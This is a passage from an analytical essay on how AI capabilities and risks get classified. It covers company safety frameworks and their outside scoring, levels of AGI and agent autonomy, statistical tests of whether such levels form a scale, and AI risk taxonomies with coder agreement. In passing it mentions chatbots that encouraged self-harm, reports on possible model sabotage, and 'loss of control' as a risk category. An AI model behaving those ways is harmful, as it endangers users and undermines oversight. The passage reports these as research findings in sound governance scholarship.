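Anthropic wanted others to copy its policy. In version 2.2, the company called its approach "exportable" and said it hoped to set an industry standard and be useful to regulators. Maslow had no such plan for his hierarchy. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a larger group of companies promised to publish frameworks. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, many of them using its policy as a model. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, made the promise in Seoul but had not published anything when Stelling and colleagues checked.

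Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the legislation that followed in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and the EU (the AI Act). Companies can comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it isn't clear what would count as a violation.

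Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written with twelve colleagues, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Rules written too early might lock in ineffective policies, and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to check what they claim. The report adds Illinois to the list of states with similar frameworks. (The idea of grading AI risks isn't confined to the West. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from a Chinese standards committee, has an appendix of principles for grading them, though nothing suggests that it came from the American companies.)

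All three pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described seem to apply here. Companies copied the first framework when nobody knew what a good one looked like, then made a joint promise in Seoul, and now face legal requirements. None of this depended on evidence that frameworks reduce risk. The laws may still be justified, because their supporters mostly want companies to reveal what they are doing, and a published framework does that even if its thresholds are badly chosen.

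California codified the practice of having a framework but not the levels themselves, which is why Anthropic could abandon its future ASLs in 2026 without asking an insurer, a court or another company. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. This arrangement avoids the problem psychiatry had with the DSM, where everyone had to use the same categories. Its drawback, also seen in Tesla's dealings with California's rules on self-driving cars, is that the company writes the description that determines its legal duties. The company then has a reason to make vague promises if it can be fined for breaking precise ones.

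### What outside scorers found

Many of the promises are vague. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic's framework (version 2.2) scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by copying its competitors' best answer to every criterion.

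One criterion was whether anyone outside the company validates its risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an ability could lead to harm. This matters more than most of the other criteria because careful testing can't make up for a threshold set in the wrong place.

| Score for outside validation of risk models | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon |
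| 10% | Microsoft |
| 0% | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, Cohere |

Even the 50% for Anthropic is too high, because it came from a sentence about audits of how well the company protects its models from theft. That sentence didn't cover the company's main risks, such as biological weapons.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on giving thresholds in numbers, and often used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help that meant. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. No company showed convincingly that the safeguards it had attached to a threshold would keep the remaining risk below the level it was willing to accept.

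The scores need some care, since a scoring scheme is a classification too. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had promised in writing. They didn't judge whether the promises were wise or whether the companies kept them. A company could earn full marks for thresholds that were far too high. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored the rest, and two more reviewed the results, which is a good way to catch mistakes but doesn't measure how far independent raters would agree. SaferAI had also helped G42 to write its framework, which came third. (The paper discloses this.)

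The overall percentages also obscure differences between companies. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16%, but xAI got 22% for identifying risks and 5% for treating them, while NVIDIA got 14% for each. Rankings also vary between projects. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, partly because AI Lab Watch looked at companies' safety work more broadly. The long list of missing items is therefore more informative than the ranking.

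Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a new field. They conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for companies to learn with than as promises that outsiders can enforce. This is a problem for the laws, which partly treat the frameworks as such promises.

### Commitments and the claims behind them

The best defence of the frameworks is that they are commitments rather than theories. Nolan claimed to have discovered how companies adopt computers, and he could be wrong. A company that promises to install a filter before releasing a certain kind of model isn't describing anything, so calling its promise invalid makes no more sense than calling a speed limit invalid.

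The promises have also had effects. Anthropic says its policy led it to build increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Some other companies have since installed similar ones. Anthropic has an interest in saying its policy worked, but the classifiers exist, and its account of why it built them is plausible.

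Anthropic has also been unusually open about its failures. In 2024 it published a list of its own lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Stelling and colleagues contrast its long public explanation of version 3.0 with changes at xAI and Google DeepMind that weakened commitments without clear reasons. Anthropic also responded to evidence better than Nolan, who expanded his model when its forecast failed. It found that its levels didn't work as planned and mostly stopped using them.

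But this defence is only partial, because a speed limit rests on claims about how cars and drivers behave, and a capability threshold rests on similar claims. Version 2.2 of the policy defined a threshold as a level of ability that signals "a meaningful increase in the level of risk" under existing safeguards, so each threshold involves a factual claim about risk. The policy also presented the required safeguards as enough to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, which is a larger factual claim.

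Applying the questions that separated the Capability Maturity Model from Nolan's stages gives a mixed result here. Breaches of the procedural rules could be clearly identified, as the late tests showed. It is harder to show that a threshold is wrong. When a model passed the biology tests, Anthropic couldn't conclude that the model was dangerous, and no result it could get quickly would have shown that the threshold was in the wrong place. The changes Anthropic made in response were honest, but they mostly replaced specific requirements with general ones, which may well be wiser but are also harder to break. In 2024, for example, it dropped the rule that tests must leave a sixfold safety margin in computing power, because nobody knew how to predict what difference a margin of that size would make.

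Companies adopted the frameworks well before anyone tested whether the thresholds are in the right place, and they have since paid for much of the evidence themselves. But a company can still abandon any particular scheme quite easily. The twelve frameworks therefore show that companies find it useful or necessary to have one, but they are little evidence of whether the thresholds are good.

Researchers still need to test whether separate teams given the same results would agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's trouble deciding about its own models suggests that teams would often disagree when a model is close to the threshold. Nobody has shown how much more harm a model just past a threshold would do than one just below it, or how much of that harm the safeguards prevent.

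It's also unclear whether thresholds do better than a simpler rule. When it became harder to rule out AI R&D-4 with confidence, Anthropic promised a sabotage report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Applying that rule only requires comparing two models, which is much easier than judging whether an AI can do all the work of a junior researcher. A company could use the same rule to decide when to strengthen safeguards, but it would then sometimes apply them to models that don't need them, and it would have to decide how many unnecessary safeguards to accept.

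## Levels of general AI ability and of agent autonomy

Anthropic's thresholds concern particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Other schemes rank AI systems by general ability, as steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Still others rank AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, by how much they do without the user's involvement.

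### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out the best-known scheme. They wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, and they pointed to the levels of driving automation as an example of how useful such a language can be. Each system gets a level for performance and a label for breadth, either narrow or general. (Level 0 is for things that aren't AI.)

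| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
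| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues didn't list the tasks or decide how many count as "most". They left the benchmark, the standard set of tests, for later because they thought creating it would be very complex and require people from many organisations and disciplines. They rightly called their own ratings approximate. For example, they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because it drew better than most people can, but they defined "Expert" as better than 90% of people who have the skill.

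Even without tests, the levels help clarify arguments about definitions. According to Morris and colleagues, researchers who said in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI meant Level 1. Several other well-known definitions fit Level 2 best, and OpenAI's, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, fits Level 4. Two people may therefore agree about what current systems can do but disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define it differently.

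A 2025 revision changed the name of Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to match the term in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, points out that such revisions follow no fixed procedure and that the choice of benchmark remains tied to the company that wrote the levels.

The tests were still missing in March 2026, when Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) published Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They proposed testing systems on ten mental faculties, giving people the same tasks, and drawing a profile of each system's strengths and weaknesses. The paper's three profiles are of hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the company announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for building tests of the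 five faculties with the largest gaps, such as attention and learning.

The follow-up also changed the comparison group from adults who have the relevant skill to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. An AI that drafts contracts better than half of that sample might still draft them worse than almost any lawyer, so "50th percentile" means something quite different in each of the company's two frameworks.

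### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had its own five levels, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. A reasoner can solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate working without tools. An agent can act for its user for several days, an innovator can help with inventions, and AI at the fifth level can do the work of a whole organisation. According to Quartz, OpenAI had shown the levels to its staff, planned to show them to investors, and believed it was at level 1 but close to level 2. ForkLog added that the company might still adjust the levels in response to feedback.

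OpenAI created the scale to track its own progress, and the reported definitions included no test for any level. None of the levels is called AGI, so Goldman (2024) asked in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* where AGI was on the scale.

These five short labels imply more than Google DeepMind's table does. Each names a different kind of ability, so using their sequence to measure progress assumes that the abilities arrive in that order. The scheme is therefore a stage model. Like Nolan's model of corporate computing, it included later stages that no one had yet observed.

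### A percentage instead of levels

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. They based their measure on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an account of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses and that underlies most clinical intelligence tests. The measure covers ten broad abilities taken from the theory, each worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

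| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 at least equals GPT-4 in every row, so it would score at least as high under any choice of weights. Its score of 57%, however, depends on how the abilities are grouped and combined. If the two kinds of long-term memory counted as one ability, averaging 2%, GPT-5 would have 55 points out of 90, or 61%. If the scores were multiplied together instead of added, as in a geometric mean, both models would get zero, because neither can store new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates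 the scores under a range of averaging rules.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that other weights could be reasonable, that a system scoring 90% with no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and that people should therefore report the whole profile. They also leave the grading to human judgement and expect scores to vary between graders. This variation could easily be measured by having several people grade the same model independently.

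### Levels of autonomy for agents

Morris and colleagues also ranked autonomy, naming each level after the AI's role, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) names its levels after the role left to the user.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI is a... | Feng and colleagues: the user is a... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Operator, who directs every action |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator, who plans and acts together with the agent |
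| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Expert | Approver, who gives permission in specified risky situations |
| 5 | Agent | Observer, who can only watch |

The two schemes place "consultant" and "collaborator" in opposite order. If a contract limited an AI system to "consultant level", the AI would help only when asked under one scheme, but under the other it would lead and occasionally ask the user for advice.

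A more substantial difference is how the two papers relate ability to autonomy. Morris and colleagues say that ability "unlocks" autonomy, and they predicted that fully autonomous assistants would probably need a Level 4 or 5 general AI. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, and illustrate it with one imaginary agent that has the same model and tools at all five levels. Both can be right, since the prediction is about when full autonomy would work well, and a developer can switch it on before then. But it's important to keep ability and autonomy separate when judging risk, because a mediocre agent that nobody supervises may do more damage than an excellent one that asks permission.

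Others soon adopted the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, uses Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) proposes five levels for robots, inspired by the driving levels and the Levels of AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) divides generality into five levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to Morris and colleagues' simple division into narrow and general. The familiar format makes all of these schemes easy to understand but provides no evidence for them, since the driving levels are themselves only a convention.

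Suppose a coding agent edits files freely, asks before it deletes anything and can't spend money. Raters might put it at level 3, 4 or 5, much as one drone could be at several levels of autonomy at once. Researchers could measure how well raters agree by having them classify a few hundred descriptions of real agents and calculating kappa. To test whether higher levels need stricter controls, they could run one agent on the same tasks at each level and count the harmful mistakes. Feng and colleagues' example, which keeps the model and tools fixed, is nearly the right design for that experiment.

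### Testing whether levels form a scale

If levels are properly ordered, a system that passes Level 4 should also pass Levels 1 to 3. The sociologist Louis Guttman turned this idea into a test in the 1940s. On a perfect Guttman scale, whoever passes a level passes all the lower ones, so the highest level passed is enough to reconstruct every other result. Real results are never that neat. To measure how close they come, count the smallest number of entries that would have to change for every row to fit, and calculate

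coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − errors / (systems × levels)

Here are invented results for six systems:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| C | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| D | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| E | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
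| F | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

C, D and E each skip a level and then pass the next one, so there are three errors. The coefficient is 1 − 3/(6 × 5) = 0.90, which is the usual cut-off for calling something a scale.

In another hypothetical set of six systems, three pass all five levels and three fail Level 1 but pass Levels 2 to 5. Changing one entry for each of the last three would make the scale perfect, so the coefficient is again 0.90, although half the systems fail only the level that is supposed to be easiest. The coefficient is high because 27 of the 30 entries are passes. Changing every failure to a pass always produces a perfect scale, so the coefficient can't fall below the share of passes. For the same reason, it can't fall below the share of failures, so a table with 27 failures and three passes, all at Level 5, would also give 0.90.

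The remedy resembles kappa. For each level, work out how often you'd be right if you always guessed the more common result, and subtract that from the coefficient:

corrected value = (reproducibility − guessing) / (1 − guessing)

In the first table, the more common results account for 6, 4, 3, 4 and 4 entries, or 21 of 30, so guessing the more common result each time gives a score of 0.70. The corrected value is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, a little above the 0.6 that researchers usually require. For the second group, guessing gives 27/30 = 0.90, and the corrected value is zero. AI researchers could easily run into this problem, because old models fail almost every item on a hard scale and new models pass almost every item on an easy one.

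Google DeepMind's levels would get a perfect coefficient whatever the data, because a system that beats 90% of skilled adults on most tasks must also beat 50% of them on most tasks, provided "most" means the same share at each level. A good result would therefore be no evidence for the scheme.

OpenAI's five levels would fail as a sequence if a system could reach a higher level without meeting the lower ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, helps scientists make discoveries, which is roughly what the fourth level requires, but it can't hold a conversation, as the first level requires. OpenAI could fairly reply that it meant the levels only for general systems. Checking the sequence would then require setting a test for each level in advance and giving all five tests to every major general model. An agent that worked unsupervised for days but reasoned worse than someone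 with a doctorate would count against the sequence, because it would meet the third level but not the second.

### What AI test scores have in common

Another approach is to test whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, without assigning levels. Factor analysis measures how much of the variation in scores a single underlying factor could account for. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that one general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on tests of mental ability, and does the same analysis for AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses more models than Krakauer did, and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 4,000 from a public leaderboard. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model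 evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | General factor explains 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 2026 | 156 | 10 | One general factor across all the tests |
| Krakauer, 2026: models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | First component explains 90% |
| Krakauer, 2026: models from September 2024 on | 4 | 4 | First component explains 64% |
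| Hardy and colleagues, 2026 | Over 4,000 | 6 | A general factor plus a separate factor for each test fits best |

There clearly is a general factor, but the percentages are probably too high. Krakauer notes that AI models aren't independent cases the way people are. Later models are better than early ones at everything, models learn from overlapping texts, and companies tune them to do well on known benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues add that many models on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few originals.

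Progress over time can create a general factor by itself. Suppose a study includes equal numbers of old and new models, and that within each group, skill at one test has nothing to do with skill at another. If the new models average four standard deviations higher on every test, each group lies two standard deviations from the overall mean, and the correlation between any two tests in the whole sample is

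2² / (2² + 1) = 0.80

When every pair of k tests has the same correlation, r, the first component explains (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k of the variance. With five tests and r = 0.80, that share is (1 + 4 × 0.80) / 5 = 84%, even though, among models of the same age, skill at one test does not predict skill at another.

Comparing models from the same period avoids much of this. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, so the factor didn't come only from mixing distant generations. He suggests that it weakened after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared, and some of them outperformed other models in mathematics but not in every area. This is plausible, but it rests on only four models. With that few, the first component has to explain at least a third of the variation even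 if the scores are random numbers, and Krakauer says that the change can't be confirmed statistically.

Researchers can also test whether scores on some benchmarks predict scores on another. This may give a different result from the factor analysis, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports for benchmarks of economically useful work.

A strong general factor supports placing models along a line from weaker to stronger, but not dividing that line into levels. Test scores would rise together, and the factor would be strong, whether 100 models were spread evenly along the line or grouped in five tight clusters with gaps between them. To support five levels, someone would have to find such gaps in a sample that included every model from the period. Even then, the gaps might only reflect when companies chose to release new models.

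Google DeepMind doesn't claim that there are natural gaps between the Levels of AGI, which Burnell and colleagues describe as treating intelligence as "a continuous, multidimensional construct". On this view, the 90th-percentile cutoff for Level 3 is like the blood pressure cutoff for hypertension, since both are lines that had to be drawn somewhere on a continuous scale. Doctors can defend their cutoff by showing what happens to patients on either side of it. Morris and colleagues predicted that some risks would change with the level, with job losses likely at Level 3 and the most extreme risks at Levels 4 and 5, but they gave no reason to expect the change at the 90th percentile rather than the 80th.

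Random variation makes hard cutoffs worse. In Haznitrama and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro took an easy memory test with pictures three times under identical conditions. It averaged 0.41 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so its level on that test would depend mostly on which run someone looked at.

### Passing hard tasks and failing easy ones

Researchers call AI abilities "jagged" because the same system can do very difficult things and fail at things most people find easy. This unevenness is a problem for any single scale, whether or not it is divided into levels. Haznitrama and colleagues show this with tests that psychologists give to patients.

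In one game, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to search the same box twice needlessly. People scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The AI models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture, although the text contained no new information. The models had difficulty using information they already had, whereas people mainly had difficulty remembering their moves.

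In another test, which asks for the missing piece of a pattern, people got 81% right when the pattern was shown in pictures and about 43% when it was written in symbols. The models tended to do better with symbols. The 81% came from a different study, and the other human samples were tiny (nine people for the symbols and eleven for the boxes), so the exact figures don't mean much. But if pictures are easier for people and symbols are easier for models, no single order of difficulty fits both.

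This unevenness matters because Google DeepMind assigns levels by performance on "most tasks", so a system's level can depend heavily on what "most" means. For example, a system might beat 99% of skilled adults on 60% of tasks and only match unskilled people on the rest. It would be at Level 4 ("Exceptional") if "most" means more than half, but at Level 1 ("Emerging") if "most" means 80%, because it would not qualify for Level 2. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high but hesitated to name a number.

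They did see the problem. They recommended that companies publish the mixture of levels behind each model's overall rating, and warned that the order in which a system acquires skills could matter for safety, for example if it learned a lot of chemistry before it could reason well about ethics. A single level would hide exactly that. (It can be misreported, too. Krakauer writes that Morris and colleagues rated current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as any level of AGI, when they had in fact rated chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall and "Competent" only on some tasks.)

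### Whether human abilities are the right yardstick

The ten-ability score also relies on tests borrowed from human psychology. People who can repeat a list of digits backwards can usually keep other things in mind as well, which is why the test is useful. A machine might pass for a different reason, perhaps because it has seen thousands of similar lists, and then fail at everything the test normally predicts. Messick's rule that a new use of a test needs new evidence is especially important when the test is given to a different kind of mind. Morris and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might lack construct validity for computers.

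Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is the best-supported account of how human abilities are organised. This is a reasonable way to decide which abilities to look for. If AGI means matching an educated adult, then an AI that can't remember yesterday's conversation falls short, however its other abilities are organised. So that models don't pass without having the ability being tested, they advise graders to reword questions a model may have seen before, and not to treat a good score on one dataset as proof. They are also wary of workarounds, such as giving a model a huge amount of text to reread because it can't form long-term memories.

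These precautions make it more likely that an AI model that passes can really do the task. They don't show that its abilities divide into the same ten as a person's, and the factor studies give some reason to doubt that they do. Ilić and Gignac's statistical model of AI test scores had a single factor covering both specialised knowledge and reading and writing, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as two abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. If the two were counted as one, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 53%.

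Burnell and colleagues also draw on human psychology, but they acknowledge more limits to applying it to machines. They think it "possible—even likely" that some aspects of human thinking aren't relevant to machines, expect to find machine abilities that people lack, and offer their list as a starting point. Like Hendrycks and colleagues' list, it has ten entries, but not all of them are the same. Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately, partly because it depends on hardware. Burnell and colleagues also include attention and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), which aren't entries on the other list.

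Researchers could settle much of this by giving the same large set of tasks to several hundred people and to as many independently developed models as they could find, then checking whether the tasks fall into the same groups for both. They would then test whether a model's score for, say, working memory predicts how well it does on new jobs that need working memory, and whether it does so better than the model's average score on everything else.

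## Lists of AI risks, and whether people apply them alike

Most classifications of AI risk list dangers, such as privacy leaks, fraud or loss of control, without ranking them, so their authors have less to prove than Anthropic or Google DeepMind had with their levels. But researchers use these lists to count incidents, auditors use them to plan tests, and in the EU an AI system's category determines its maker's legal duties. At least for counting and legal duties, different people have to put the same case in the same category.

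### How the MIT repository grew

The largest list is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland compile from other people's lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) explains that authors use the same word for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government spies on its citizens.

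In April 2024 they searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. Together with references and experts' suggestions, this gave them 17,288 records. They screened these using software that learned from their choices and put the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 7,945, when they were no longer finding relevant documents. The software had placed one of four papers they already knew to be essential several thousand records further down, and they found it only by switching to another model. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

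Five researchers then copied out the risks, keeping the original wording where they could, and three sorted them into categories. Each risk had one coder, who consulted the team when necessary.

The MIT AI Risk Repository listed just over 700 risks when it launched in 2024. Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* describes an update that brought it to 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The repository's own *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more documents that December. The repository now holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

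The team sorts these entries by cause and by type of harm. To classify the cause, they record whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. Each of these questions has a third option, "other", for mixed or unclear cases, so there are 27 possible combinations. The types of harm are grouped into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains.

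Slattery and colleagues started from two existing schemes, one of them a list of risks from language models by Weidinger and others at DeepMind. They coded some risks, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated this until every relevant risk had a place. This is a sensible way to organise a collection of risks, but, as with Nolan's stages, it guarantees a good fit, so the fit is no evidence that the categories are distinct.

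### What authors mention and what happens

A list merged from other lists shows what the original authors thought worth mentioning. If 20 documents mention biased hiring software and one mentions a failure that could kill thousands of people, the merged list has 20 entries for the first and one for the second. The documents also aren't independent. The collection includes several closely related papers by Weidinger's group, so the same ideas appear more than once. Those papers also supplied the starting categories. Greenberg's study of the muscle disease literature showed how easily repetition can be mistaken for independent support.

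Slattery and colleagues say they didn't record how likely or severe each risk is. They still suggest that organisations use the categories to "inform resource allocation decisions", which is hard to do without that information.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier version of the repository with the AI Incident Database and with the risk sections that developers write for models they publish on the Hugging Face website. The database is a public collection of reported failures and harms, and it had 869 incidents at the time.

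| MIT domain | Researchers' lists | Developers' descriptions | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system failures (two domains) | about 40% | 81% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 17% | 4% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 6% | 10% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 7% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 18% | under 2% | 4% |

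Researchers mention socioeconomic and environmental harm more than four times as often as it appears among the incidents, and misinformation about half as often. These differences don't show that researchers worry about the wrong things, because incident databases rely mostly on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that such reports favour sudden, dramatic events and those reported in English. A credit-scoring program that penalises certain postcodes for years may never make the news. Rao and colleagues also allow for this bias, and regard the researchers' emphasis as foresight.

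The number of incidents is also a poor measure of the amount of harm. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching database entries for 2025, which covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few entries summarised many conversations.

### One deepfake in four lists

Three other lists show how much a list depends on where its entries come from. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that AIR 2024 has 314 types of risk, drawn from government regulations and company policies. AIR 2024 therefore records what governments and companies have chosen to restrict. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, has only three broad groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The EU's code of practice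 for general-purpose AI, which draws heavily on the companies' own frameworks, names four systemic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists them as cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Rao and colleagues mention a deepfake video from before the 2024 election that falsely showed the US congressman Rob Wittman endorsing military support for Taiwan's ruling party. The four lists would place it roughly as follows:

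| List | Category for the deepfake |
|---|---|
| MIT repository, by cause | Human, intentional, after release |
| MIT repository, by harm | Malicious actors and misuse, though misinformation also fits |
| AIR 2024 | Disinformation, among the societal risks |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use |
| EU code of practice | Harmful manipulation, if one video is serious enough to count |

These labels are compatible, but they lead to different totals. Someone counting misinformation might include the video under AIR 2024 and leave it out under the MIT domains. The EU code might not cover it, since the code is about large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

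The word "systemic" causes more confusion, because the International AI Safety Report and the EU code use it differently. In the report, systemic risks are effects on society as a whole, such as job losses. In the EU code, they include a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, which the report counts as malicious use. A minister who asked two advisers for a briefing on systemic AI risks could therefore get papers about different risks.

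Some differences are deliberate. The AI Incident Database offers several classifications side by side, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some classify incidents by cause and others by harm. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs incidents sorted by cause, while a health ministry counting injuries needs them sorted by harm.

### How far coders agree

Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether outsiders can apply their categories consistently. In a related test, Rao and colleagues gave the risks in Slattery and colleagues' repository to a language model, which chose the same domain as the human coders 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches were arguable. For example, one entry warned that AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The repository classified it under discrimination, while the model chose misinformation.

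The domains overlap, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, but their coders had to pick the single most relevant one. That rule makes coders disagree even when they understand a case in the same way. Suppose 30% of cases fit two domains equally well, and each coder picks one of the two at random. Two coders will then differ on half of those cases, or 15% of the total, even if they agree on all the rest. The DSM-5 trials had a similar problem with patients who had several disorders. Letting coders record every domain that applies would remove most of the disagreement caused by forcing a single choice.

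*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, uses the MIT repository's classification by cause but drops the "other" options, leaving eight types (2 × 2 × 2). In the repository, 21% of the coded risks had "other" as the responsible party, either because humans and AI caused the risk together or because the source didn't specify. A RiskNet coder has to assign such a case to either humans or AI.

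A few papers on incidents do report how well people agreed. Mengesha and colleagues had raters decide whether each incident matched a precisely worded question. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) describes a taxonomy of AI security incidents, *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a taxonomy of failures in measuring AI systems, and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes a taxonomy of breakdowns in the services that run AI models. The figures in the table are kappa values, which correct for chance agreement, though the third row may use a different index.

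| Study | What people sorted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | Injuries involving self-driving cars, 3 raters | 0.56 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Chatbot incidents, 4 raters | 0.68 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | 5 security incidents, 3 raters | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 31 service breakdowns, 4 possible causes | 0.89 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | 20 incidents, 2 raters | 1.00 |

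The perfect score is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the sample was small and one of the two raters had written the taxonomy. Two raters who agree on only 86% of incidents in the long run would still agree on all 20 in a sample about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ = 0.049).

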